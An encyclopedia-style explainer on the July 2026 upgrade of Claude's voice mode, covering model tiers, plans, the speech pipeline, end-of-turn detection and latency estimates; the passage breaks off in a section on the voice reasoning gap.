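# The July 2026 upgrade of Claude's voice mode

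## What voice mode is and what changed in July 2026

Claude is an AI chatbot from Anthropic. Its voice mode lets users speak to it instead of typing, and Claude answers aloud. Anthropic's *Think through hard problems in voice mode* (2026), a blog post published on July 23, announced three changes. Voice mode, which had run on one small model, could now also run on two larger ones. It could use outside services that the user had linked to Claude, including Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar. It also worked in more languages, and the post lists ten, including English.

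The models are the trained neural networks that write Claude's answers, and Anthropic offers them in tiers. Haiku is the smallest and fastest, Sonnet is larger, and Opus is the most capable. The tier names stay the same while Anthropic replaces the models behind them every few months. Anthropic's *Release notes* date Opus 4.8 to May 28, 2026 and Opus 5 to July 24, one day after the voice announcement. Anthropic launched Fable, a tier stronger than Opus, in June 2026, but its help page *Use voice mode* still excluded Fable from voice conversations on November 9.

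A user starts a voice conversation by tapping a sound-wave icon beside the text box. Since July 2026, the conversation has opened with the model the user last chose in text chat, and the user can switch models partway through from a menu. Voice mode runs what Anthropic calls the "fastest version" of the chosen tier. Claude begins its reply only after the user has stopped speaking.

### Voice mode and dictation

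Claude also has a dictation feature, which is easy to confuse with voice mode because on a phone its microphone button is next to the sound-wave icon. Dictation turns speech into text in the message box. The user can correct the text before sending it, and Claude replies in writing. In voice mode, Claude replies aloud and the user doesn't need the keyboard, although the app saves a transcript in the chat history. The user can also type during a spoken conversation, for example to enter a web address or code, and then go back to talking in the same conversation.

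Anthropic's summer 2026 guide, *How to choose between voice mode and dictation*, recommends dictation when you already know what you want to say and voice mode when you are still working it out. Dictation suits long, messy requests and any task whose result you want to read, copy or edit. Voice mode suits rehearsing a negotiation with Claude playing the other side.

Anthropic has not always distinguished voice mode from dictation by name. In March 2026 one of its engineers, Thariq Shihipar, announced a "Voice Mode" for Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, that let developers speak their instructions. *Anthropic rolls out new Voice Mode for Claude Code assistant* (Çelebi, 2026) reported that about 5% of users had it at first. However, Anthropic's November help page states that Claude Code has dictation but not voice mode, so the March feature counts as dictation despite its name.

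### From the first beta to the July upgrade

Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, confirmed in March 2025 that the company was working on voice features. A public beta followed in late May. It worked only in English and only in the iOS and Android apps, and offered five voices. Users could talk about documents and images, and the app displayed key points while Claude spoke. Alex Albert of Anthropic described it as an "early implementation". VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI had offered spoken conversation in ChatGPT since late 2023. Free users could expect to send 20 to 30 voice messages before reaching their usage limit.

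The beta was not really hands-free. In *Using voice mode on Claude Mobile Apps*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had hoped to use it while cooking or walking his dog, and was disappointed to find that he had to press a send button after everything he said. He then discovered that the app would send the recording automatically after about five seconds of silence. He no longer needed the button, but Claude received each question only after that pause, which is long for a conversation.

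Anthropic dealt with this in early 2026 by adding a hands-free mode, in which the app listens continuously and replies at a natural pause. The launch date is uncertain. On February 5 TestingCatalog, a site that looks for unreleased software features, showed an upgraded voice mode that Anthropic was preparing for the web and desktop. By May 22 an earlier version of Anthropic's help page *Use voice mode* described hands-free as the default.

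The May help page also covers push-to-talk, in which the user holds down a button while speaking, and mentions "multilingual input in beta". Five days later, TestingCatalog's *Anthropic plans expanding Claude Voice Mode to more languages* (2026) reported that push-to-talk was still unreleased in the mobile app and that only English worked. Anthropic seems to have updated its documentation before the app. Android Authority's *Anthropic is preparing a major multilingual upgrade for Claude Voice Mode* (2026), which relied on TestingCatalog's findings, reported that 18 more languages were in preparation.

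Both features began reaching phones in mid-June. Dataconomy reproduced a June 15 post in which a user shared screenshots of the new settings. Android Authority's *Claude's biggest Voice Mode upgrade yet is finally rolling out* reported that the language menu and the choice between hands-free and push-to-talk had appeared on an iPhone, while other users were still waiting. Some people had therefore been speaking other languages with Claude for weeks before the July announcement. MacRumors' *Claude Voice Mode Gains Opus and Sonnet Model Support* (2026) also treated the languages as an earlier addition. The July post made the languages official on every plan, still with a beta label.

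### Which model voice mode used before July

The sources contradict each other about which model earlier versions of voice mode used. In the July post, Anthropic wrote that "until now" voice mode had run only on Haiku. The Next Web's *Claude’s new voice mode isn’t chasing natural. It’s chasing your to-do list* put that statement directly after its mention of the 2025 launch, which suggests that Haiku had powered the feature from the start. But coverage of that launch in heise online's *Claude*, BusinessGhana and Tom's Guide's *Claude 4 just got a massively useful upgrade* names Claude Sonnet 4 as the default model.

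The 2025 reports are the better evidence for which model voice mode used at launch. All three probably rely on the same Anthropic material, so they are not independent confirmations, but their writers worked from the company's documentation in the week of the release and named a specific model version. Most likely, voice mode started on Sonnet 4 and Anthropic later moved it to Haiku.

Anthropic has not published a date for that move. It plausibly came with the release of Haiku 4.5 on October 15, 2025, or soon after. Anthropic presented Haiku 4.5 as its fastest model and as a match for Sonnet 4 in coding, computer use and agent tasks, so a switch could have shortened the wait before each reply without giving up much quality. On this reading, "until now" refers only to the period just before July 2026, and paying users were getting back a Sonnet model, from a much newer generation, while Opus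 was new to voice mode.

### How new the connected apps were

Voice mode could already use some connected apps in 2025. Paying subscribers could ask about their Gmail messages and Google Calendar appointments, and companies on the Enterprise plan could add Google Docs. Android Authority still described this as a current feature for paying users on May 28, 2026, but Anthropic's help page from May 22 lists web search and no connected apps. Anthropic also presents access to email, calendars, documents and Slack as new in its summer guide.

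Anthropic may have dropped the Google connection when it rebuilt voice mode for hands-free use, in which case Android Authority was describing the 2025 version. Or the connection may have survived and the help page left it out. Anthropic hasn't published anything that shows which is true. The July upgrade clearly widened the range of apps and let Claude change things in them. The 2025 launch reports describe Claude looking up information and reading it out, whereas the July post describes it moving a meeting by half an hour and drafting replies to email.

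Early hands-on evidence was limited. In Android Authority's *Claude's voice mode is getting a lot more useful* (2026), a reporter asked Claude to check the reminders on a phone, and Claude picked out one about booking cinema tickets. ChatGPT's voice mode only offered to explain how to check reminders. The result favors Claude, but Claude's apps had been able to manage reminders on iPhones since September 2025, so the trial is weak evidence of how well voice mode works with services such as Slack or Notion.

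### What free and paid users got

All users received the upgrade in beta on phones, the web and the desktop app. Voice conversations counted toward each plan's regular usage limits. The July post divides the rest as follows.

| | Free plan | Paid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Models in voice mode | Haiku | Haiku, Sonnet and Opus |
| Connected apps | One | All that the user has connected |
| Languages | All available | All available |

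Engadget's *Claude's voice mode just got smarter*, published the same day, described the free plan in the same terms. An Engadget guide from August says free users also get Sonnet, but the August 4 version of Anthropic's own guide lists Sonnet, Opus and the choice of model as features of paid plans.

That guide also lists connected apps only under paid plans, which conflicts with the one app promised to everyone in the July post. According to the help page, the free plan still included one connected app on November 9, 2026.

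Anthropic writes on its November help page that voice mode can use the same models as text chat and that the selection depends on the user's plan, but it doesn't name the models on the free plan. Taken literally, this would give free users Sonnet in voice mode if they have it in text chat, which could explain Engadget's August version. But MacRumors had already found the line about plans in the documentation on July 24, when Anthropic was telling free users that they would get Haiku, so the wording doesn't indicate a later change. Anthropic's last explicit position, from the summer of 2026, is that free users get only Haiku, and it neither confirms nor revises this on the November page.

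### Anthropic's reasons and its promise of more

Anthropic said it added the larger models because people had started using voice mode differently. After hands-free conversation arrived, it wrote, users went beyond quick questions and began working through real business problems aloud, in longer sessions. The company had chosen Haiku for its speed, and Haiku kept these conversations quick "but not always deep". Engadget similarly wrote that Haiku reduced the delay and handled simple questions but could struggle with complicated requests. Anthropic suggests using Opus and Sonnet for more complex conversations, such as talking through a client pitch and asking Claude to find gaps in the logic, or comparing several explanations for why a video went viral.

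The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic is the only source for it. The company didn't say how long these sessions ran or how many people had them, and it published no comparison of Haiku's and Opus's spoken answers. It also had a commercial reason to make the change, since the larger models were a benefit of paid plans.

Anthropic told Engadget that the release was "focused on intelligence and tool access", that it was continuing to invest in voice, and that it would have more to share later in 2026. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic had left the underlying speech technology unchanged. Anthropic did not quite say this in its statement, though of the three announced changes, only the added languages might have required new speech technology.

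It is unclear whether the promised voice work had arrived by the start of December. Anthropic's *Release notes* as of November 30 have no entry for a new voice mode, but they also omit the hands-free launch, the June rollout and the July upgrade, so the missing entry doesn't show that the work hadn't arrived.

The help page does show one extension of the feature. In August voice mode worked only in ordinary chats, not in Claude Cowork, the part of the product that handles longer office tasks. On September 16 Anthropic began to merge chat and Cowork for Pro and Max subscribers. By November 9 voice mode worked in any conversation in the merged version, even while Claude was working on a task. Anthropic still labeled the feature a beta.

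## How a spoken turn is processed

A turn is everything one speaker says before the other answers. To respond to a user's turn, a voice assistant must detect when the user has finished, recognize the words, write a reply and speak it. Developers often build voice assistants as cascaded systems, which chain together separate models for speech recognition, text generation and speech synthesis. The table shows how such a system processes one turn.

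| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio capture | Sound at the microphone | A stream of short audio frames | Noise or other voices mix with the user's |
| End-of-turn detection | Audio frames | A signal that the user has finished | The signal comes during a pause, or too late |
| Speech recognition | Audio frames | A transcript | Words are wrong or missing |
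| Text generation | The transcript and the earlier conversation | A written reply | The reply starts late or answers a misheard question |
| Speech synthesis | The written reply | Audio | The speech starts late or sounds wrong |
| Playback | Audio from the network | Sound from the loudspeaker | The speech breaks up |

The steps can overlap. A recognizer can transcribe the beginning of a question while the user is still asking it, and a synthesizer can speak the first sentence of a reply while the language model writes the second.

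### What Anthropic has disclosed

An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Engadget that voice mode is turn-based. On the web and desktop, the user's words appear in the message box as they talk. Claude most likely uses a cascaded system, which fits this live text, the saved transcripts and the models shared with text chat, but Anthropic has not described its speech models. The transcripts alone don't prove that the system is cascaded. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) report in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* that GPT-Live, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT Voice, takes in audio directly and still supplies a transcript separately.

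Anthropic announced on its trust center, where it publishes security information, that it had added ElevenLabs, a speech technology company, for text to speech in the Claude for Work mobile apps. Willison found the notice in May 2025. In *Anthropic's Claude uses Elevenlabs technology for speech features* (2025), The Decoder inferred that Anthropic either had not trained its own audio models or had not made them good enough.

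ElevenLabs was still a supplier two days before the July 2026 upgrade. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' policies, has copies of Anthropic's list of subprocessors from July 9 and July 21. Subprocessors are outside companies that handle customer data for Anthropic. Both copies list ElevenLabs for text to speech, and the later one links the entry to the help page for voice mode.

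However, Anthropic lists ElevenLabs only for Claude for Work, the version it sells to organizations. This limit looks deliberate, because the same list has entries for the Free, Pro and Max plans, including two identity verification companies. Anthropic may use a different synthesizer for consumers, or the entry may be incomplete, since running two synthesizers for one feature would be extra work. The list therefore confirms the ElevenLabs report only for business customers.

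Anthropic has not named the speech recognizer. In 2025, Willison could not tell whether the company had built its own or used an existing one such as OpenAI's Whisper. *Anthropic оновлює голосовий режим Клода* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the upgrade, noted that Anthropic had not explained which speech technology it used. None of the 20 companies on the July 2026 list has speech recognition as its stated purpose. Anthropic may run the recognizer itself on rented servers, use the one in the phone's operating system, or buy the service from one of the cloud companies on the list.

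### Detecting the end of a turn

The app splits the microphone signal into short frames, each perhaps 20 milliseconds long. A voice activity detector, a small program or model, labels each frame as speech or silence. Background voices make this harder, because the detector can label a television as speech when the user has stopped talking or never started. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from real calls by Hippocratic AI, a company whose voice agents phone patients. Errors in detecting the main speaker fell from 15.0% with a commercial recognizer to 2.4% with the company's own. The company was judging its own product, but the 15.0% error rate shows how often ordinary software can fail in a noisy home.

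The simplest end-of-turn detector is a timer that treats the turn as finished after a set length of silence. But people pause in the middle of a sentence to find a word, and a timer can't distinguish that pause from the end of the turn. With a threshold of 0.3 seconds, the assistant would start answering a user who stopped to think for half a second. A threshold of two seconds would avoid that interruption but delay every reply by two seconds, even after a simple "yes". *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes the same dilemma in OpenAI's earlier voice systems, where the language model could not start until the detector had decided that the turn was over.

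Popoca Moran and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They built two cascaded agents that negotiated freight rates in Spanish, one in the Pipecat framework and one in LiveKit, with the same recognizer, language model and synthesizer. A program played recordings of one speaker to each agent over 77 calls. Pipecat's detector waited for at least 0.2 seconds of silence and LiveKit's for 0.55 seconds before a second small model judged whether the speaker had finished. Pipecat split the caller's lines in the middle 513 times, almost once per line, and LiveKit did so 43 times.

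The splits did little harm because Pipecat joined the pieces before it answered, and the two voices overlapped only once. A short threshold can therefore work if the system can reverse a wrong decision before the user hears anything. LiveKit more often made the opposite mistake of waiting too long. In 31% of its responses, its detector classified the caller's turn as unfinished and waited the maximum of 2.5 seconds instead of the usual 0.58 seconds.

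In *Voice-Light* (Braun, 2026), a simple timing rule did better than two trained detectors, although a detector that also uses the words and intonation should in principle beat a timer. The test used 1,673 silences from real conversations, of which 37 were pauses and the rest were finished turns. The timing rule, which used only the silence detector Silero, caught 95.6% of the finished turns before a 0.8-second timeout and cut off one pause. Braun's trained model also cut off one pause but caught only 12.5% of the finished turns, so most users would have waited for the timeout. Pipecat's trained detector could act much sooner, but it cut off five pauses and was still slightly slower on average than the timing rule. The cut-off rates are rough because the test included so few pauses, but the low catch rate of Braun's model is much more reliable because it is based on more than 1,600 finished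 turns.

Developers can also shorten the wait by having the language model prepare a reply while the user still has time to pause. Braun's system begins preparing a reply after as little as 0.16 seconds of silence but doesn't play it yet. If the user continues or the final transcript contains different words, the system discards the draft. Anthropic has not said whether voice mode prepares replies early.

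### Hands-free mode, push-to-talk and interruptions

In hands-free mode, the app has to detect by itself when the user's turn ends. Anthropic writes that Claude can handle natural pauses and that users may speak at their own pace, but it advises people whom Claude keeps interrupting to pause less between thoughts. The length of a silence therefore evidently matters, even if the app also considers other cues. Anthropic has not published the threshold, and the help page doesn't describe a setting for changing it. Anthropic recommends hands-free mode for quiet places where the microphone picks up only one voice.

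Push-to-talk avoids the dilemma because the user marks the end of the turn by releasing the button. The user can pause for ten seconds without losing the turn, and the system doesn't need to wait for silence after the last word. Sounds from the room can't start a turn, although they can cause errors in the transcript while the user holds the button. But the user needs a free hand, which makes push-to-talk impractical during much of the cooking and driving for which people want a voice assistant.

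If Claude starts too early or answers the wrong question, the user can interrupt by speaking, and Claude stops to listen. This makes a fairly short threshold more tolerable, because a user who is wrongly cut off is briefly irritated but doesn't lose the whole question. The microphone has to stay on while Claude speaks, but this doesn't make voice mode full-duplex. The app only has to detect speech and stop the playback, and Claude responds once the user has finished speaking.

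The app can also stop when the user doesn't want it to. Anthropic warns that background noise can cause false interruptions. A simple detector also treats words like "uh-huh" or "ok" as interruptions, though people say them to show that they are listening. In a separate test of 15 calls per system, Popoca Moran and colleagues played such words while the agent was speaking. With default settings, Pipecat stopped in 26 of 28 cases and LiveKit in 21 of 22.

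In five of those 30 calls, the agent then took an "ok" as agreement and registered a deal. In one of them, the caller's "ok" cut the agent off as it began to make an offer. But the conversation log contained the full offer, including a closing question that the caller never heard, so the "ok" looked like a yes. Braun prevents this by keeping in the conversation history only the audio that the user's browser confirms it has played. Anthropic has not explained how Claude records a reply that the user cuts short. A user who interrupts is safer saying "yes, move the meeting" than just "yes".

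### From audio to text and back

Speech recognition often adds nothing to the wait, because it runs while the system is still checking whether the turn has ended. In the freight calls, the transcript was ready before the detector made that decision in more than 99% of responses. Accuracy is the bigger problem. The two cascades got about 5% to 6% of words wrong, but about 13% of money amounts. Error rates also differ by language.

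In one recorded line, the caller said "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred" in Spanish. The transcript left out "five hundred" in 20 of 26 calls, and the language model usually went on negotiating from 18,000. The audio was telephone quality and came from a single speaker, so the rates don't apply to Claude's app. Any cascaded system would pass on such an error in the same way, because the language model never receives the lost words.

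Mukherjee and colleagues likewise argue that many apparent reasoning errors in voice systems are input errors. Very short answers are a common source because they give the recognizer little context for telling "no" from "now" or "five" from "fine". Their system gives one-word transcripts to a second model, which uses the rest of the conversation to choose among similar-sounding words. The check reduced errors on such answers from 2.4% to 0.2% and took 100 milliseconds. Moving from Haiku to Opus might help Claude notice that a sentence makes no sense, but it can't recover a number that the recognizer dropped. Checking the transcript can show whether an odd answer came from a recognition error.

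The language model receives the transcript and the earlier conversation, then writes a reply. How long this takes depends on the model and whether it has to fetch something first. A tool call (a request to outside software) added about a second in each system that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested. Anthropic also warns that using several tools at once can add a short delay.

The synthesizer then turns the text into audio, and the user's device plays it. In the voice system of *TASTE2* (2026), the speech generator caused the most delay. During playback, a late packet of data leaves a gap in the speech. Uberti and Malkani describe how WebRTC, a standard for live audio that OpenAI uses, can stretch the sound slightly to cover a gap and then play faster to catch up. For choppy speech, Anthropic advises checking the internet connection, closing demanding apps and making sure the battery has enough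 charge.

### Adding up the wait

Latency is the delay between the end of the user's speech and the start of the spoken reply. For a cascaded system, it is roughly a sum:

**latency = silence threshold + recognition + time to the model's first sentence + synthesis + network**

The recognition term covers only the work that remains after the silence threshold has passed. The other terms depend on whether the system waits for the complete reply before starting the synthesizer or streams the reply, sending each sentence as soon as the model has written it.

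The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements of Claude. The system waits for 0.7 seconds of silence, and the recognizer takes another 0.1 seconds. The language model starts writing after 0.5 seconds and produces 50 words per second. Its reply has 15 sentences of 10 words each. Each sentence lasts four seconds at a normal speaking rate, and the synthesizer takes 0.4 seconds to produce it. The network adds 0.2 seconds.

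| Part of the wait (illustrative) | Sentence by sentence | Complete reply first |
|---|---|---|
| Silence threshold | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| Recognition | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Writing by the model | 0.7 s | 3.5 s |
| Synthesis | 0.4 s | 6.0 s |
| Network | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| **Total before the user hears anything** | **2.1 s** | **10.5 s** |

Both versions do the same amount of work, but with streaming, most of it happens while the user is listening. The first sentence plays for four seconds, and the second takes only 0.6 seconds to write and synthesize, so it is ready in time. The wait before speech starts therefore grows with the length of the first sentence rather than the whole reply. An opening sentence of 30 words would add 1.2 seconds.

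The wait in this example also depends heavily on how the system detects the end of the turn. Push-to-talk would remove the silence threshold and reduce the wait to 1.4 seconds. The five-second pause that Willison found in the 2025 beta would raise it to 6.4 seconds, even with streaming.

Measured systems show the same pattern. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a test of voice agents that use tools, a cascade that ran its stages one after another took 8.78 seconds to say its first word, though the tools may have taken some of that time. *FireRedChat* (2025), which describes a voice system with interchangeable parts, recommends streaming text out of the recognizer and into the synthesizer to shorten the delay.

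Popoca Moran and colleagues built two cascades, one with Pipecat and one with LiveKit. With streaming, they took a median of 1.8 and 2.1 seconds, respectively, to answer without a tool call. Over all responses, the medians were 2.6 and 3.1 seconds. LiveKit was slower mainly because its audio traveled to a cloud server and back, while Pipecat ran on the same computer as the test program. The frameworks' own latency figures left out most of this travel time and were 9% and 22% lower than the delay the listener experienced.

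Some published figures are lower because they leave out part of the delay. Braun reports a median of 0.76 seconds over 36 turns, but he measured from the silence detector's final decision until the server produced audio. This excludes the silence before that decision and the time the audio took to reach the user's loudspeaker. Mukherjee and colleagues aim for a total below one second, with 0.15 to 0.3 seconds for end-of-turn detection and recognition together. In the freight calls, LiveKit's usual end-of-turn wait alone was about twice the upper end of that range.

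*TASTE2* timed a consumer product, ChatGPT Voice, in the official mobile app on March 13, 2026, before OpenAI introduced GPT-Live. The delay averaged 1.37 seconds. It was 1.06 seconds after the shortest question and 2.24 seconds after a minute-long question. Anthropic has not published a latency figure for Claude's voice mode. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, counts a reply as late if it takes 2.75 seconds or more, or 4 seconds or more if it involves a tool call. By that standard, the 2.1 seconds in the example would be acceptable.

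People answer each other about ten times faster than that. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers and colleagues, 2009) studied recorded conversations in ten languages. According to the review *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the average gap between a yes-or-no question and its answer was 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. Another review, *Human turn-taking development*, cites a newer study of 24 languages that found an average gap of 59 milliseconds.

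A gap of 200 milliseconds is too short for a person to hear the end of a question and only then plan an answer. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put the time needed to produce speech at more than 600 milliseconds. They conclude that listeners predict the end of a turn and prepare their reply before it comes. A system that waits for silence can't reply as quickly, because its silence threshold alone is often longer than the human gap. The delay compares worst with human conversation when the question is simple, since few users would expect a harder task, such as critiquing a client pitch, to be answered within a fifth of a second.

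### What the transcript leaves out

A transcript contains the words but not the pitch, volume, speed or rhythm of the voice. "I'm sure we can meet that deadline" looks the same on the page whether the speaker sounded confident or hesitated for two seconds before "sure". If two people talk at once, the transcript may run their words together or leave out one person's. Some recognizers can also filter out words like "um" and "er". The two frameworks in the freight study sent the same recognizer different default settings for such words.

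Uberti and Malkani write that OpenAI's earlier cascaded systems ignored tone and pacing. They were promoting a newer design, but their point follows from how a cascade works. The lost information can be important. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, use hesitation, breathing and signs of distress to decide how their agent should speak to a patient. A developer could detect such cues in the audio and pass them to the language model as notes alongside the transcript. Anthropic has not said that it does this.

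In the July post, Anthropic recommends practicing for an important conversation and asking Claude for feedback on "your communication style". If Claude receives only a transcript, it can point out problems in the wording, such as a main request that came too late, an answer full of jargon, or three apologies. It can't judge whether the user spoke too fast, mumbled or sounded nervous. If the user asks about tone, Claude might still comment, but it would be guessing from the words.

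Users can test whether Claude receives more than their words by giving the same short speech in two separate conversations, once in a lively voice and once in a flat one. If Claude's comments on the delivery don't reflect the difference, it probably received only the words. The saved transcripts also show whether pauses and filler words were kept. For feedback on pace, volume or nerves, a recording and a colleague are more reliable.

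## What choosing Haiku, Sonnet or Opus changes

Users can choose a tier in voice mode but not a particular model within it, and the menu shows no version numbers. The conversation opens with the tier last used in text chat, but Anthropic writes on its November 9 help page that voice mode automatically switches to the latest generation of that tier. Someone who uses an older Opus in text chat will therefore hear answers from the newest one.

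In its summer guide, Anthropic suggests that paying users switch to a more capable model when a conversation gets harder. For example, a user could go through the day's appointments with Haiku and then change to Opus to discuss a job offer. Since July 1, 2026, Anthropic has let administrators on Enterprise plans control which models their staff can use, and this presumably applies to voice mode too.

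Anthropic apparently considered including Fable, which voice mode still lacked in November. TestingCatalog's *Claude Code Managed Agents and model selector for Voice Mode* (2026) reported on June 10 that an iPhone version of the app contained references to a voice menu with Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and "even Fable". Anthropic hasn't explained why it left Fable out, or which model answers when someone opens voice mode after last using Fable in a text chat.

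### New models after the upgrade

The automatic switch matters because Anthropic replaced the models in all three tiers within eleven weeks of the July upgrade. The dates below come from Anthropic's release notes.

| Tier | Newest model on July 23, 2026 | Later launches |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 (October 7) |
| Sonnet | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5.5 (September 28) |
| Opus | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 (July 24), Opus 5.5 (September 22) |

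If the switch already worked this way in July, someone who always chose Opus spoke to three models in about two months. Anthropic hasn't said how soon after launch a new model reaches voice mode, so the exact dates are uncertain.

Free users waited longer for a better model. In June, TestingCatalog identified the voice model as Haiku 4.5 and noted that Anthropic had not upgraded it in some time. Because the free plan kept Haiku in July, free users probably didn't get smarter answers until Haiku 5.5 came out in October. Reviews from July and August therefore describe models that voice mode has since replaced.

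### What "fastest version" could mean

Anthropic didn't define "fastest version" in the July post or repeat the phrase on the November help page. It could mean that Claude reasons less before it answers, that Anthropic runs the same model faster, or just that users get the newest generation.

Reasoning here means text that a model writes for itself before answering, to work through steps and correct mistakes. Developers control the amount with a setting called effort. Opus 5 has five effort levels, from low to max, and uses high by default, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that measures the speed and ability of AI models, describes effort as the recommended way to configure performance and latency in Sonnet 5. Haiku 4.5 only lets developers turn reasoning on or off. Anthropic could therefore make any of the three tiers answer sooner by reducing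 or turning off reasoning.

Anthropic also sells a faster option called fast mode. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes it as the same model with the same abilities, producing up to 2.5 times as many tokens (pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word) per second. For Opus 5, developers pay twice the standard price per token.

The "fastest version" in the July post is probably not fast mode. Anthropic's November guide to fast mode in Claude Code states that Sonnet and Haiku don't support it, while the July post applies the phrase to every model in the menu. Subscribers also pay separately for fast mode in Claude Code, while voice conversations count toward the regular usage limits. Fast mode also does little to shorten the wait before the first token, which is the delay a listener notices most. Anthropic could still run its own app on a faster configuration that it doesn't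 sell.

The newest model in a tier isn't always the fastest. Artificial Analysis lists Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 67 tokens per second, while *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Opus 5.

The best-supported reading is that Claude reasons less in voice mode, since Haiku, Sonnet and Opus all allow this and it shortens the silence before a reply. Anthropic may also serve the models faster, a combination it suggests to developers for simple tasks. The July post says Claude "listens, pauses to think, and then responds", but Anthropic wrote that sentence to explain that voice mode takes turns, so it is weak evidence that Claude reasons at length before speaking.

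### What a spoken Opus answer costs in waiting

Artificial Analysis measures how long a model takes to produce the first token of its answer, after any reasoning. Its figures for Haiku and Opus models of the same generation come from the 4.5 models of autumn 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Claude 4.5 Haiku* lists 1.16 seconds for Haiku without reasoning and 22.29 seconds with it. For Opus 4.5, Artificial Analysis measured 1.34 seconds without reasoning and 13.12 seconds with it.

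These times can replace the invented model speed in the earlier latency example. In that example, the silence threshold, recognition, synthesis and network together took 1.4 seconds, and the first sentence had 10 words, or about 13 tokens. The last column gives the total latency.

| Model | Reasoning | First answer token | Tokens per second | Speech starts after about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Off | 1.16 s | 94 | 2.7 s |
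| Opus 4.5 | Off | 1.34 s | 68 | 2.9 s |
| Opus 4.5 | On | 13.12 s | 67 | 14.7 s |
| Haiku 4.5 | On | 22.29 s | 108 | 23.8 s |

Without reasoning, the listener waits only about 0.2 seconds longer for Opus than for Haiku. Many users wouldn't notice the difference, which is a third of the silence threshold in the example. Reasoning adds 12 seconds with Opus and 21 with Haiku, which would end most conversations. The totals are rough because Artificial Analysis tested the models through Anthropic's developer service, not the voice app, and the newer models may start faster or slower.

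Although Haiku is smaller than Opus, it takes longer when both reason, probably because it writes more. At the measured speeds, the delay added by reasoning corresponds to roughly 2,300 tokens for Haiku and 800 for Opus, so choosing Haiku for speed makes sense only if it doesn't reason much before answering.

Sonnet's delay is harder to estimate. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* says Haiku 4.5 runs "up to 4-5 times faster" than Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet produced a fifth as many tokens per second as Haiku, its first 10-word sentence would take about 0.7 seconds to write instead of 0.14, and the reply would begin roughly half a second later, which would be noticeable but tolerable.

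After the first sentence, writing speed hardly matters, because even Opus 5, at 52.8 tokens per second, writes about 16 times faster than the voice in the example reads aloud. For the same reason, fast mode would make the first sentence arrive only about 0.15 seconds sooner.

Fast mode would help much more if Opus reasoned briefly before answering. A private 150-word plan is roughly 200 tokens, which would take Opus 5 about 3.8 seconds to generate at normal speed and 1.5 seconds in fast mode. Anthropic could plausibly use fast mode to offer a little reasoning without making the pause too long.

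The larger models are also more expensive. Developers pay $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for Haiku 4.5, and $5 and $25 for Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Subscribers don't pay per token, but Opus probably uses up a plan's limits sooner because it costs five times as much. Anthropic hasn't published how many minutes of conversation each tier allows.

### How much more capable the larger models are

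Artificial Analysis combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score, the Intelligence Index. It changes the tests from time to time, so scores are comparable only within the same version of the index. Haiku 4.5 scored 17 in one comparison and 7 in a later one, although the model hadn't changed. Opus 5's score of 61, from July 2026, can't be compared with either number.

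Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* does use the same version for both models, and gives Haiku 17 points and Fable 53. Voice mode doesn't offer Fable, but Anthropic wrote in September that Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. If that is right, Opus 5.5 would score about three times as high as Haiku 4.5, which answered everyone in voice mode until July. The current difference between the tiers is probably smaller, because Haiku 5.5 has replaced Haiku 4.5. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5.5 as a faster and cheaper complement to Opus 5.5.

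The same comparison lists Fable 5.1 at 65 tokens per second, faster than the published figure for Opus 5, so writing speed is unlikely to be why Anthropic keeps Fable out of voice mode. Cost is a more plausible reason.

However, models get their best scores when they reason a lot. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5 at maximum effort took an average of 25.5 minutes per task in the index. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Opus 4.5 beat every human candidate on a two-hour engineering exam that Anthropic uses in hiring. For that result, Anthropic ran the model at high effort, with several parallel attempts and a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens. At 67 tokens per second, using up that budget once would take 16 minutes, which is too long to wait for a spoken reply.

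A model is weaker without reasoning but still useful. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 70 with reasoning and 60 without on the 2025 version of the index. If voice mode turns reasoning off, users should expect a similar drop from the advertised scores. The drop is probably largest on problems with many dependent steps, such as comparing two mortgages over 20 years. It should matter less when someone asks Claude to play a skeptical client, because the user supplies much of the thinking in the next turn.

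### Whether spoken answers match typed ones

Some reporters concluded in July that voice mode had caught up with text. Hall wrote in *Anthropic upgrades Claude voice mode with more powerful models* that the change brought voice mode in line with Claude's "text-based intelligence". eWeek's *Anthropic Expands Claude Voice Mode With Opus, Sonnet, and 11 Languages* (2026) went further and claimed that Claude could now "think as hard out loud as it does on the page".

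Neither statement follows from the announcement. Voice and text now share three model tiers, a real change for paying users. But in text chat, people can also use Fable and give Claude minutes to work on a question. If "fastest version" means less reasoning, even Opus would reason less in voice mode than in text.

Researchers have found a large difference in other voice systems. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) introduced VERA, a benchmark of math, web, science, long-context and factual questions, each rewritten to sound natural when spoken but remain as hard as before. The paper defined the voice reasoning gap as follows.

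**gap = average over all tasks of (best accuracy in text − best accuracy in voice)**

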